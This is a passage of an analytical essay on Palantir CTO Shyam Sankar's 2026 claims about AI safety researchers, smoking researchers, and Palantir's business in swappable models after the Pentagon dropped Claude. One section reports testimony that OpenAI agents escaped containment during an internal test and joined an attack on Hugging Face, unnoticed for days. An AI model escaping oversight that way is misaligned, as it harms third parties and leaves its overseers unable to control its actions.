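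Sankar's dates are also confused. Effective altruism is about 15 years old, and Globaia dates its central organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism, to 2011. The group that worried about AI in the early 2000s was the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its ideas spread into effective altruism afterwards. The fear is much older than both groups. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 about machines that pursue a purpose their makers did not want. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codes, wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention humanity would need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell people how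 to control it.

### Where a belief comes from

Even if Sankar is right about the 2,000 researchers, the vast majority and the cult, that would not make the warnings wrong. An epidemiologist who chose the job out of religious duty can be right about an epidemic. By the same reasoning, the fact that Sankar's company sells AI software does not make his optimism false.

He partly accepts this. *Smoking Becomes Trendy In Silicon Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) quotes a longer extract in which he says that once people see the critique as theological, they can "weigh it against the empirical facts". That is good advice whatever the critique's origins. Some of the facts are uncomfortable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told the New York council about AI agents that reached the open internet during an internal OpenAI test and took part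 in an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. "It took days for OpenAI to find out," he said. One such incident is far from extinction, but it is evidence about whether companies can control what they build.

Sankar gave Douthat a better argument than the one he used on CBS. He said models keep improving and asked why anyone should expect a sudden cliff after which they "turn us into house cats." If progress is gradual, people should be able to find and fix problems in weak systems before strong ones arrive. The usual reply is that gradual improvement can still cross a threshold, such as the point where people can no longer check the machine's work. Coxon testified that AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. If he is right, the threshold may depend more on how much checking people give up than on a jump in the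 models' ability.

Sankar also told Douthat that doom-talk was a "fundraising shtick". This is hard to reconcile with his charge of religious delusion, because a person running a sales pitch does not have to believe it, though he could have meant that executives were fundraising and researchers were deluded. Coxon had already disputed the fundraising explanation. In a post quoted by Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that many senior people soften their language for the press but "express fear privately". According to press accounts that Goertzel summarises, Coxon also left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, which is evidence against a commercial motive on his part.

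#### Shared money and shared opinions

Sankar's complaint is more persuasive as a doubt about whether safety researchers reached their views independently. If most of them read the same essays, took the same career advice and applied to the same funders, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose a researcher is twice as likely to raise the alarm if the danger is real as if it isn't. If ten researchers raised the alarm after reaching that view separately, the odds that the danger is real would go up by a factor of 1,024 (two multiplied by itself ten times). If all ten took the view from one essay and checked nothing, the odds would only double.

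Goertzel makes this kind of case about Coxon, though he builds AGI systems and so has his own reasons to dislike calls to stop. He writes that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that reportedly took money from two of the movement's funds. In 2022 Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, according to a think tank's reading of its filings. Good Ventures funds Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Goertzel concedes that the individual records no longer seem to be public. If the account is right, Coxon held his views about AI before he worked on a frontier model, and his resignation is weaker evidence of what he saw inside the companies than it first seemed.

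A dominant funder can also narrow a field without intending to. A young researcher who thinks the risk is exaggerated may find few grants for saying so and may move to another subject. The specialists who remain will then be more worried than the researchers who left.

But similar warnings come from people the movement did not train. Hinton had spent decades on neural networks before he left Google in 2023 and began speaking publicly about the danger. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, has also warned of it publicly. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed in September that development needs to slow down, although two of the directors who voted to dismiss him in 2023 had ties to effective altruism. An executive may have commercial reasons for wanting a slowdown, so the warnings from Hinton and Bengio are stronger evidence. Yann LeCun, the third winner of that Turing Award, thinks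 the fears are greatly exaggerated. He has worked on the same technology for as long as they have, which suggests that the science itself is in real dispute.

### What Sankar would do instead

Sankar wants the industry to focus on economic growth, national security and safe engineering. Maxwell reports that Sankar would make companies responsible for building AI safely and leave its use in fields such as medicine and defence to the agencies that already regulate them. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, would judge a program that reads X-rays as it judges other medical devices.

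This view has considerable merit. The same model can be harmless when it drafts emails and dangerous when it calculates drug doses, and a medical regulator knows much more about doses than a new AI agency would. Legislators who regulated the models themselves would have to decide which ones are dangerous before anyone knew how customers would use them.

The main objection is that the dangers Coxon and Kokotajlo describe can arise before there is any use to regulate. OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test, when the company had not sold them to a hospital or an army, so no medical or transport regulator would have been watching. Sankar would presumably answer that OpenAI should have built them more safely, but his plan includes nobody to check. Competition makes that worse. Coxon said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop,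 and a company that delays to act responsibly falls behind its rivals.

Defence is a special case because the agency already in charge, the Pentagon, is also the customer. When Sankar recommended leaving military uses to existing agencies, the Pentagon had not published its findings on the Minab strike.

His proposal was close to existing federal policy. According to Izaguirre (2026), in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, Congress had not acted, and in late September President Trump signed an agreement with AI companies on voluntary steps that largely let them police themselves. States and cities were trying to fill the gap, and the New York council was considering ten bills on the day Coxon testified.

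### The politics of 2026

The administration was hostile to effective altruism before Coxon resigned, as Hegseth had shown in February when he announced the ban on Anthropic. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'Attempted Coup'* that in mid-September, when Coxon's warning was all over the news, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" and Sankar used the phrase "attempted coup" in an attack on the ideology behind those fears. Sankar's language on CBS a month later was milder.

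Effective altruism was an easy target. Much of the public first heard of it through Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive who championed the movement and is serving 25 years for fraud. He was back in the news in September, when he asked the Supreme Court to overturn his conviction. The movement also has political ambitions. Quiroz-Gutierrez names the Open Philanthropy Action Fund among the aligned organisations that now lobby for AI regulation. It is fair for opponents to raise this, and for the movement to raise Palantir's own spending on lobbying.

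Effective altruism has close links to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor, and Bankman-Fried's businesses put about $500 million into the company in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. An attack on effective altruism in October 2026 was therefore also an attack on the supplier that the Pentagon had just removed. Anthropic's case for one of its two conditions on military use, the limit on autonomous weapons, was largely technical, and the Pentagon can test it whatever the company's staff believe. If the staff are seen as a cult, both conditions look like matters of faith that the Pentagon does not have to answer.

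## The claim that AI researchers have taken up smoking

As an example of the religious faith he sees in Silicon Valley, Sankar told Brennan that "so many AI researchers have started smoking" to show one another how much they believe in AI. When Brennan objected that this made no sense, he said that these smokers trust AI to cure cancer and are showing their colleagues that their "chips are all in". He called the outlook a "mass psychosis" and a "social delusion", according to the extract that Gruber reproduces.

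Sankar named no researcher or company in the exchange and did not say where he had heard the claim. He introduced it as one of "so many interesting stories" about the people who build AI, which sounds more like an anecdote he had heard than something he had investigated. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that Sankar cited no evidence, and the French article *Les chercheurs en IA se mettent à fumer* made the same point. The phrase "so many" does not indicate how many people he meant.

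Some AI researchers certainly smoke. About 3 percent of Americans with graduate degrees do, and at that rate 60 of Sankar's 2,000 researchers would smoke for ordinary reasons. The real number may be higher, because some of the industry's workers come from Europe and Asia, where smoking is more common, as Business Insider noted in an article that Maxwell summarises. To support Sankar, someone would have to find researchers who started recently for the reason he gave, though even one named person would help. TechSpot and Gruber both wrote about the claim without quoting a researcher who confirmed or denied it.

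### Founders, investors and nicotine pouches

The nearest published evidence is a September 2026 Business Insider report that some start-up founders had taken up smoking, partly because a cigarette break is a relaxed way to meet investors. One of them, Avi Schiffmann, who runs the wearable AI company Friend, told Business Insider that before a smoker develops lung cancer, "our AI robots are supposed to have cured that".

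Sankar attributed this same reasoning to researchers a few weeks after it appeared in print. He may have read the article and misremembered who was smoking, or heard a similar joke elsewhere. Schiffmann's "supposed to" sounds like a joke. Even if he meant it, he was explaining why he did not worry about cancer, and did not say that he smoked to prove anything to other people.

Nicotine has also returned to some technology offices, including Palantir's. Gioino (2026), in *Palantir and other tech companies are stocking offices with nicotine products*, reported in March that companies hoped it would make their staff more productive. The nicotine start-ups Lucy and Sesh put vending machines in Palantir's Washington office, and Palantir pays to fill them. Audacy's *Some tech companies are stocking office vending machines with free nicotine pouches* reports that a Palantir spokesperson confirmed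 to The Wall Street Journal that employees and guests over 21 can take the pouches free. Users hold the pouches under the lip and burn no tobacco, so they do not face a cigarette's risk of lung cancer. The machines are evidence that people in the industry like nicotine, but people who use pouches to concentrate are not counting on a cure for cancer.

A wider fashion among young people could also explain a few new smokers among researchers. Feltman, Kovac and colleagues (2026), in *The data say smoking is down. The vibes say something else*, discussed talk of a cigarette revival among young Americans. Smoking rates remained low, but experts thought social media, stress and changing attitudes might be bringing the habit back.

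### From a television remark to a trend

An X account called Fireside Alpha posted a clip on the day of the interview, with a caption that began "Palantir CTO reveals", which treats the claim as true. Most of the English-language articles followed on 13 October, including IBTimes UK's *Some AI Researchers Are Taking Up Smoking as a 'Flex'* (2026), whose full headline ends with "Palantir CTO Says". Italiano's article for the men's site BroBible, *AI Researchers Are Specifically Picking Up Crushing Cigs* (2026), doesn't attribute the claim to Sankar in its headline but does in its summary.

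By the next day the story had reached Asia, with some details changed. Utusan Malaysia's *Penyelidik merokok selepas yakin AI mampu sembuhkan kanser* (2026) referred to "segelintir" (a handful of) researchers, where Sankar had said "so many". TechSpot had joked that the researchers' machine god resembled the one in Warhammer 40,000, a science-fiction game. *疯狂！硅谷AI研究员抽烟证明信仰* (2026), on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, attributes the Warhammer comparison to Sankar, but it does not appear in the transcript extract.

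The American radio presenter Kim Komando covered the story on 15 October in the episode *AI researchers take up smoking*. On 16 October, Amprazis (2026) covered it in Greek in *Παράνοια στη Silicon Valley* ("Paranoia in Silicon Valley"), and Klassekampen (2026) covered it in Norwegian in *Røyking er inn* ("Smoking is in").

| Date | Source | Headline | Summary or text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 October | TechSpot | States it as fact | "Assuming this is true" |
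| 13 October | IBTimes UK | Attributes it to Sankar | He offers no evidence |
| 13 October | Italiano | States it as fact | Sankar "claimed" it |
| 13 October | Quiroz-Gutierrez | Attributes it to Sankar | He cited no evidence |
| 13 October | Maxwell | States it as fact | No evidence of how common it is |
| 14 October | Utusan Malaysia | States it as fact | A handful "reportedly" smoke |
| 14 October | 凤凰网 | States it as fact | Nobody can independently verify it |
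| 15 October | *AI researchers take up smoking* | States it as fact | States it as fact |
| 16 October | Klassekampen | States it as fact | States it as fact |
| 16 October | Amprazis | States it as fact | States it as fact |
| 16 October | Gruber | Attributes it to Sankar | He names nobody |

Eight of the eleven headlines present the smoking as a fact. Several writers were more careful further down, but many people read only the headline. *Fortune* used the wording "claims" in the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, attributing the statement that researchers are smoking to Sankar. But the page's title, which browsers and search engines can display, includes the words "tech insiders are reportedly taking up smoking", which omits Sankar's name and widens the group from researchers to insiders.

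Klassekampen went furthest, reporting that AI researchers had put away their running shoes and gathered in the smoking corner. It then presented Sankar as unhappy about the trend, which he thought was a sign of mass psychosis. A Norwegian reader would have thought he was commenting on an established fact, when the claim about researchers had come from him.

Maxwell wrote on the local news site SFist that Schiffmann had "told Fortune" about the robots that would cure lung cancer, but *Fortune* was quoting Business Insider. Klassekampen credited the remark correctly. Maxwell's error makes one September interview look like two, which makes the evidence for a trend seem slightly stronger than it is.

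Gruber checked the transcript and pointed out that Sankar had named nobody. He guessed that the smokers work at Anthropic, and in his headline he identified the AI they expect to cure cancer as "Claude, Probably". Nothing in the exchange supports this. He had found the story through Ben Collins, chief executive of the satirical newspaper The Onion, who recalled that the paper had run a similar joke 13 years earlier, about a man who drank five Diet Cokes a day and left the consequences to doctors.

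### What a cure for cancer would leave

Even if the researchers exist and are right about AI, smoking would be a bad bet, because most of the Americans it kills die of something other than cancer.

Cigarettes kill more than 473,000 American smokers and former smokers a year, according to the U.S. Surgeon General's 2024 report *Eliminating Tobacco-Related Disease and Death*. About 610,000 Americans die of cancer each year, and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids attributes about 30 percent of cancer deaths to smoking. It also attributes to smoking more than 110,000 deaths a year from respiratory disease, mainly chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which gradually restricts airflow in the lungs.

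| | Deaths a year |
|---|---|
| All deaths from smoking | 473,000 |
| Cancers caused by smoking (30 percent of 610,000) | 183,000 |
| Deaths left if AI cured every cancer | 290,000 |
| – from respiratory disease | 110,000 |
| – from other causes, mostly heart disease and stroke | 180,000 |

A perfect cure for every cancer would therefore leave about 61 percent of smoking deaths. HHS, the federal health department, put smoking's share of cancer deaths slightly higher in 2014, at one in three, which would leave 270,000 deaths, or 57 percent. Schiffmann mentioned only lung cancer. Smoking causes about 106,000 lung cancer deaths a year (85 percent of 125,000), so curing that disease alone would leave 367,000 smoking deaths, more than three-quarters of the total.

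These are national totals, but smoking also raises an individual's risk of death, by an amount that depends on how much and how long that person smokes. The American Cancer Society's *The Health and Economic Burden of Tobacco Use* reports that smokers have a 3.38 times higher risk of death from cancer and a 13.31 times higher risk of death from respiratory disease. Smokers also put other people at risk, since secondhand smoke kills more than 19,000 Americans a year.

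The cure is not close either. AI already helps doctors find cancer. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists working with AI detected 29 percent more breast cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it. Treatment is harder, partly because cancer is hundreds of diseases, and a drug that stops one may do nothing against another. TechSpot wrote in October 2026 that the promised cure had "failed to materialize" and noted that any new treatment must still go through clinical trials, which take years.

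However, the delay is a weaker objection than it seems. Most people diagnosed with lung cancer are 65 or older. A researcher who started smoking at 30 in 2026 would turn 65 in 2061, which gives AI 35 years to produce a treatment and get it through trials. An optimist could reasonably expect that to be enough. The deaths from heart disease and other lung diseases are a much stronger objection, unless the researcher expects AI to cure those too.

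### Whether smoking would work as a signal

Sankar's story depends on what economists call a costly signal. Anyone can say they believe in AI, so saying it proves little. An action is more convincing if someone who was only pretending would have too much to lose by taking it.

Michael Spence set out the theory in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using education as his example. An employer cannot see how able an applicant is. But if a degree takes much more effort for less able people, only able people will find it worth getting, so it is a reliable sign of ability even if the course taught nothing useful. Laurence Iannaccone applied similar reasoning to religion in *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992). He argued that strict groups demand odd clothes, diets and other sacrifices because these keep out half-hearted members who would enjoy the group's benefits and contribute little. If AI researchers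 were a cult, as Sankar says, one might expect them to adopt a harmful and slightly shocking habit like smoking.

For smoking to be an informative signal, believers must also expect less harm from it than pretenders do, and the difference is only moderate. Call the harm from a lifetime of smoking 100, and suppose that 40 of it comes from cancer, in line with the death figures. A believer who puts the chance of a timely cure at 90 percent expects to avoid 36 of those 40 points, leaving an expected harm of 64. For a sceptic who puts the chance at 10 percent, the expected harm is 96. If colleagues' admiration is worth 80 on the same scale, only the believer smokes, so colleagues can tell the two apart. If it is worth 50, neither smokes. If it is worth 120, both do, and colleagues can't tell from the smoking who believes in a cure.

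Sankar described people who were betting on a cure for cancer. Smoking would be a much stronger signal of their belief in AI if they instead expected it to cure every disease soon. With the same probabilities, the believer's expected harm from smoking would then fall to 10 and the sceptic's to 90.

Someone who is only pretending can also quit later. Prabhat Jha and colleagues found in *21st-Century Hazards of Smoking and Benefits of Cessation in the United States* (2013) that people who quit before 40 avoid about 90 percent of the extra risk of death from continuing to smoke. An ambitious 28-year-old who believed none of it could smoke outside the office for five years, win the admiration and quit with fairly little harm to their health. Addiction could keep them from quitting, but young people routinely underestimate that risk, so it would not deter many of them.

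Colleagues would also have to know what the cigarette meant. Tens of millions of Americans smoke without any opinion about AI, and smoking already has another meaning in Silicon Valley. Maxwell reports that Jake Jolis, a partner at the investment firm Zeno Ventures, told Business Insider that founders who smoke can seem less anxious to please investors, which may make them more attractive. This interpretation has nothing to do with curing cancer. Jolis had backed two smokers without seeking them out, and both had done well, but two founders are far too few to show anything about smokers.

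TechSpot raised a gloomier possibility, that the smokers doubt there will be a future to worry about. A researcher who expects AI to cure cancer and one who expects it to kill everybody by 2040 both have less reason to fear getting cancer decades from now. Sankar told CBS that most AI researchers belong to a doomsday cult, yet he saw their smoking as a sign of hope. A public bet that US cancer deaths will halve by 2040 would show that hope more clearly, because a sceptic would expect to lose money and someone who expected extinction would not expect to collect any winnings.

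## Palantir's interest in replaceable models

Palantir gains a good deal if people believe that the Pentagon dropped Claude without trouble, because it sells the software that lets a customer change models. Sankar said on CBS that choosing and switching models had been driving the company's commercial growth, Stan reported. A customer who believes models are easy to replace has a reason to buy from Palantir and less reason to sign a large contract directly with OpenAI or Anthropic.

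### The layer between model and user

Palantir does not develop large language models. It earns its money from software that works on top of other companies' AI, so it spends very little on equipment. The Information's *Palantir’s rocket ship growth* puts its capital spending from January to June 2026 at just $22 million, against operating cash flow of $2.1 billion.

The model and the platform are what economists call complements. A customer needs both, so a lower price for one leaves more money for the other. In an invented example, an insurer would pay up to $12 million a year for a tool that processes claims. If only one model is good enough, its maker can ask for $7 million, which leaves at most $5 million for Palantir. If four models do the job equally well, competition might push the price down to $2 million, and Palantir could then ask for up to $10 million. Palantir therefore wants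 models to be good and easy to replace, and its own platform to be hard to replace.

Ryan Taylor, the chief revenue officer, gave investors an example on 2 November, according to 6ix's *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), an automated transcript. He said that Nvidia had trained its open models further until its smallest outperformed its largest, and that it could now retrain the small one in a couple of hours on a single chip. Taylor quoted Nvidia as saying, "We couldn't have started this process until we built the workflows in Palantir." Nvidia can therefore change its model quickly, but moving those workflows to another company's software would presumably take much longer.

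The Pentagon is in a similar position. *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic's Mythos A 'National Security Moment'* (Jain, 2026) reports that Emil Michael told CNBC on 1 May that relying on a single partner for AI was irresponsible. Yet in March, weeks after the ban, the Pentagon had made Maven a permanent programme, which would make it easier to adopt across the military, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026). Officers can now choose between ChatGPT and Grok, but they use both through Palantir.

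Palantir seems unlikely to refuse the Pentagon as Anthropic did, at least in wartime. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, said in March that the Pentagon should have "wide license" to use AI products because America's adversaries will build them anyway. But Mathews (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’*, also quotes him as "totally in favor" of limits on how domestic agencies use AI, and he thought technology companies should impose those limits on themselves. He said the Pentagon had no plans to use the products on Americans. If that changed, he would have to choose between serving the Pentagon and keeping a limit much like one of Anthropic's.

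### What Palantir earns

Palantir's results for the third quarter of 2026 were its best so far. Revenue rose 96 percent from a year earlier to $2.3 billion, and American companies paid it more than the US government did for the first time (Gerut, 2026, *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*).

| Customers | Revenue, July–September 2026 | Share of total | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
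| US commercial | $984 million | 43% | 148% |
| US government | $953 million | 41% | 96% |
| Outside the United States | $376 million | 16% | About 27% |
| Total | $2,313 million | 100% | 96% |

Commercial customers worldwide accounted for $1.168 billion, just over half of the total, according to 金融界's *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Net income more than doubled to $1.13 billion, and Palantir now expects at least $3.559 billion from US commercial customers for the full year, according to Dina's *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time* (2026). Total contract value grew much more slowly, rising 6 percent to $2.9 billion.

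These figures fit Sankar's claim about what drives commercial growth but do not prove it. Palantir told investors that demand for "sovereign AI", its name for AI that customers control themselves, had driven the strong growth in US commercial revenue, but that is nearly the same claim from the same company, not independent evidence. The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic may have made customers more nervous about depending on one model, but Palantir's US commercial revenue was already growing by 121 percent a year in the third quarter of 2025, months before the ban.

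The ban did not visibly reduce Palantir's government business either. Its US government revenue rose 39 percent, from $687 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $953 million in the third, while the Pentagon was removing Claude. Federal agencies committed $629.7 million to Palantir from January to March, three times as much as a year earlier, according to a tally in *Swappable*, by the newsletter divergentcompute. But growth had been even faster in the previous three months, so the newsletter did not attribute the increase to the ban. It also found no evidence that Palantir had lobbied for restrictions on the model makers, and noted that the company had to bear the cost of moving Maven off Claude.

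Investors have reason to care whether the move went well. *Swappable* quotes an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson who upgraded Palantir's shares on 2 July. The analyst argued that recent government restrictions on frontier models showed the danger of depending on one supplier, but that a company like Palantir would "only experience a minor transition" as it swapped models. An admission three months later that Maven's transition had been difficult would have undercut that argument.

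### From "integrated with Anthropic" to "wealth tax"

Palantir sounded less relaxed in March. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reported on 4 March that Maven contained many prompts and workflows built with Claude, according to two people familiar with the matter. One of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. The day before, Karp had warned, without naming Anthropic, that the government could nationalise the technology of Silicon Valley companies that both take white-collar jobs and "screw the military".

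He was more careful on 12 March, when he told CNBC that Palantir's products were integrated with Anthropic and said of the Pentagon's phase-out that "currently, it's not phased out", according to TradingPedia's *Palantir maintains AI ties to Anthropic despite Pentagon flag* (2026). He told Mathews the same day that Palantir was "still in the middle of all this", and added, "It's our stack that runs the LLMs." He needed to reassure commanders that Maven still worked and investors that it would keep working without Claude.

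Sankar still wanted a settlement, telling reporters that month, "I hope we can find a way to resolve it," according to Semafor's *Palantir CTO says US has ‘lost deterrence’* (2026). A settlement would have spared Palantir the rebuilding that Reuters described. His hope does not show that he feared the switch, because he also argued that it was in the national interest for AI companies to work with the Pentagon. But he was not yet treating Claude's departure as unimportant.

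By June, Karp was openly attacking the model makers. At an event near San Francisco, he told customers that a large language model company would not "care about you at all" and would leave them "feeling poorer and less safe". *Palantir CEO Pounces On Anthropic Spending Backlash* (Bratton, 2026) describes Palantir's offer to have its forward deployed engineers, who work at the customer's site, build applications that use models from several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The customer can then see how much each model costs for each task.

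The complaint about cost had some basis. Model makers charge by the token, and Uber's chief technology officer said the company had used up its AI budget for the year within a few months as its use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, grew. But Bratton had also heard customers complain that Palantir's own software, which can cost a large company tens of millions of dollars a year, was too expensive.

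Karp went further in a CNBC interview on 1 July, saying businesses were "livid" about paying for "tokens that create no value" while handing their data to the AI companies. He called the prices a "wealth tax". He also asked whether the country was going to "outsource the battlefield" to "the consensus view in Silicon Valley", as Farrell (2026) reported in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp doesn’t hold back in interview*. He argued that the model makers had described their products as dangerous to everyone without making clear how they would protect a customer's intellectual property.

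Karp was talking about competitors. Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* observed that Palantir increasingly competes with OpenAI and Anthropic to be the platform through which companies and governments use AI, and both have begun hiring forward deployed engineers. Karp may be right about the bills, but he also has a reason to exaggerate them. In the same interview, he called Anthropic's Dario Amodei a "historic figure" and said he had never seen anything like the company's success, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its products create no value.

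### Nemotron for government

Palantir announced a new product with Nvidia on the day of that interview, according to *Swappable*. The product lets government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure run their own versions of Nemotron, Nvidia's open-weight models.

NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* describes an arrangement in which an agency installs Nemotron on its own computers, which can be "air-gapped" (completely cut off from unsecured networks). The agency trains the model further on its own data and keeps the resulting weights. Palantir's software controls which data the model and each user may see, and records what they do. The agency can collect the corrections staff make while using the model and train it again on them.

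Nvidia's open Nemotron models address the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic better than another closed supplier's models would. Judge Katsas reasoned that the Pentagon would always need the next version of Claude, which Anthropic would have trained. If Nvidia stopped publishing new versions of Nemotron, an agency could continue training the one it had. But the agency would have to do more of the training and testing itself, and it would still depend on Palantir's software. Nvidia also benefits from giving the models away, because they run on the chips it sells.

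An open model also has to be good enough. Taylor's best example was the defence contractor L3Harris, which had trained open models on its own data. In under 48 hours it had one that cut costs by 95 percent and outperformed the frontier model it had been using. L3Harris called the results preliminary, and Palantir chose which customers to quote. A small model trained for one job can plausibly beat a general model at it, but may do much worse on questions it wasn't trained for, which intelligence officers using Maven must often ask.

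Palantir had been selling Nemotron to the government for three months when Sankar told CBS that the Pentagon was using it. Sankar is the only source for that claim, though Michael's statement in May that the Pentagon was adopting open models gives it some support.

### Still a partner of Anthropic

Eighteen days after the CBS interview, the technology newsletter Stratechery published a longer conversation between Sankar and its author, Ben Thompson. Thompson noted that Anthropic's national security work had gone through Palantir, and asked whether Sankar regretted it. Sankar said he did not, and added, "We still work with Anthropic, we work with both frontier labs" (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*). He agreed that Palantir had been "stuck in the middle" and thought many of those involved had probably handled the dispute badly.

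This is consistent with the ban, which bars Claude from Pentagon work but not from Palantir's commercial business. Microsoft had reached the same conclusion about its own non-defence projects in March, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*. Palantir also has a commercial reason to keep Claude, because it advertises a free choice of models and its offer would be weaker without one of the best. Palantir itself does not use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but Sankar said that commercial customers may choose their own models.

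Two of his remarks to Thompson complicate what he told CBS. He said that since the dispute Palantir had put a lot of work into letting customers swap models safely. If so, swapping was harder or riskier in February than the company's advertising suggested. He also spoke of "both frontier labs", presumably OpenAI and Anthropic, which implies that he ranks Anthropic above Google and xAI, the suppliers of two of the Pentagon's replacements.

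He also expects Chinese developers to stop releasing open-weight models once they feel they have reached the frontier. Customers would then have fewer good models to switch to, and Nvidia's would matter more.

### Whether the models are interchangeable

In April 2025, before the dispute, Sankar was already saying that models had become a commodity and that the value lay in the tools for using them safely on a large scale. TBPN Digest's *Palantir's Shyam Sankar on enterprise AI autonomy, defense reformation* (2025) adds that Palantir was running several models in parallel. Sankar did not invent the argument to excuse the loss of Claude, although it already suited Palantir's business then.

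Anthropic and OpenAI did not respond to Bratton about Karp's attack. The obvious reply is that some models are better than others and customers pay more for the better ones. In June, Anthropic was projecting $11 billion in revenue for one quarter, while Palantir expected about $7.7 billion for the whole year. If models were interchangeable, buyers would have moved to the cheapest, and Anthropic could not have charged enough to annoy Uber. Some of that spending may be waste, as Karp says, but most of it probably isn't.

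Pentagon IT workers were reluctant to give up Claude after the ban because they considered it better than the alternatives, according to DIGIT, which cites Reuters. Michael later reported that users preferred ChatGPT. Both reports could be true, since which model is better can change in six months.

Palantir's sales argument depends on differences between models. If they were all equally good, a customer could pick one and would rarely have a reason to switch. Switching is worth paying for when one model is better at a task now and another will be better in a few months. But the argument fails if one model is so much better that customers cannot do without it, because they would then go directly to its developer. Claude was close to being such a model on the Pentagon's classified networks in early 2026, when it had no rival there.

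### How far to trust Sankar

Sankar's two statements about Claude deserve different amounts of trust. A false answer about whether Maven still used Claude would have been risky, because thousands of Maven users could have contradicted him.

Sankar's statement that operations did not suffer deserves less weight, because admitting a problem would hurt Palantir and he may not know of one. Palantir's engineers can see whether a tool runs and how often people use it, but headquarters staff who receive a bad summary are more likely to discover the mistake, and they may not tell Palantir.

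Sankar could be right despite Palantir's commercial interest. A company that makes money from interchangeable models has a strong incentive to make them easy to replace, and Palantir had seven months to prepare, with its most important military customer watching. Reuters' report of rebuilding is compatible with his claim, because Palantir's engineers could have struggled through the summer without officers noticing. Botching the change might also have lost Palantir business, but its government revenue kept growing.

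That last point is weaker than it looks. Agencies pay under contracts they signed earlier, and a headquarters that depends on Maven cannot easily drop it just because its summaries have become slightly worse. The Pentagon also has a reason to call the change a success, because it told the courts that it could manage without Anthropic. Palantir and the Pentagon know the most about the switch, but both benefit from saying it worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between a buyer and a seller would normally be.

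Sankar can also be careless with numbers, as the count of Maven's users he gave Congress in 2024 suggests, and he gave no measurement to support his claim of "no effect." *Swappable* proposed a fair test in July, saying its case for replaceable models would fail if the migration caused documented harm to Maven or lost Palantir a contract. Neither had been reported publicly by early December. A lost contract would probably have become known by then, but a decline in the quality of Maven's answers could stay secret for years.
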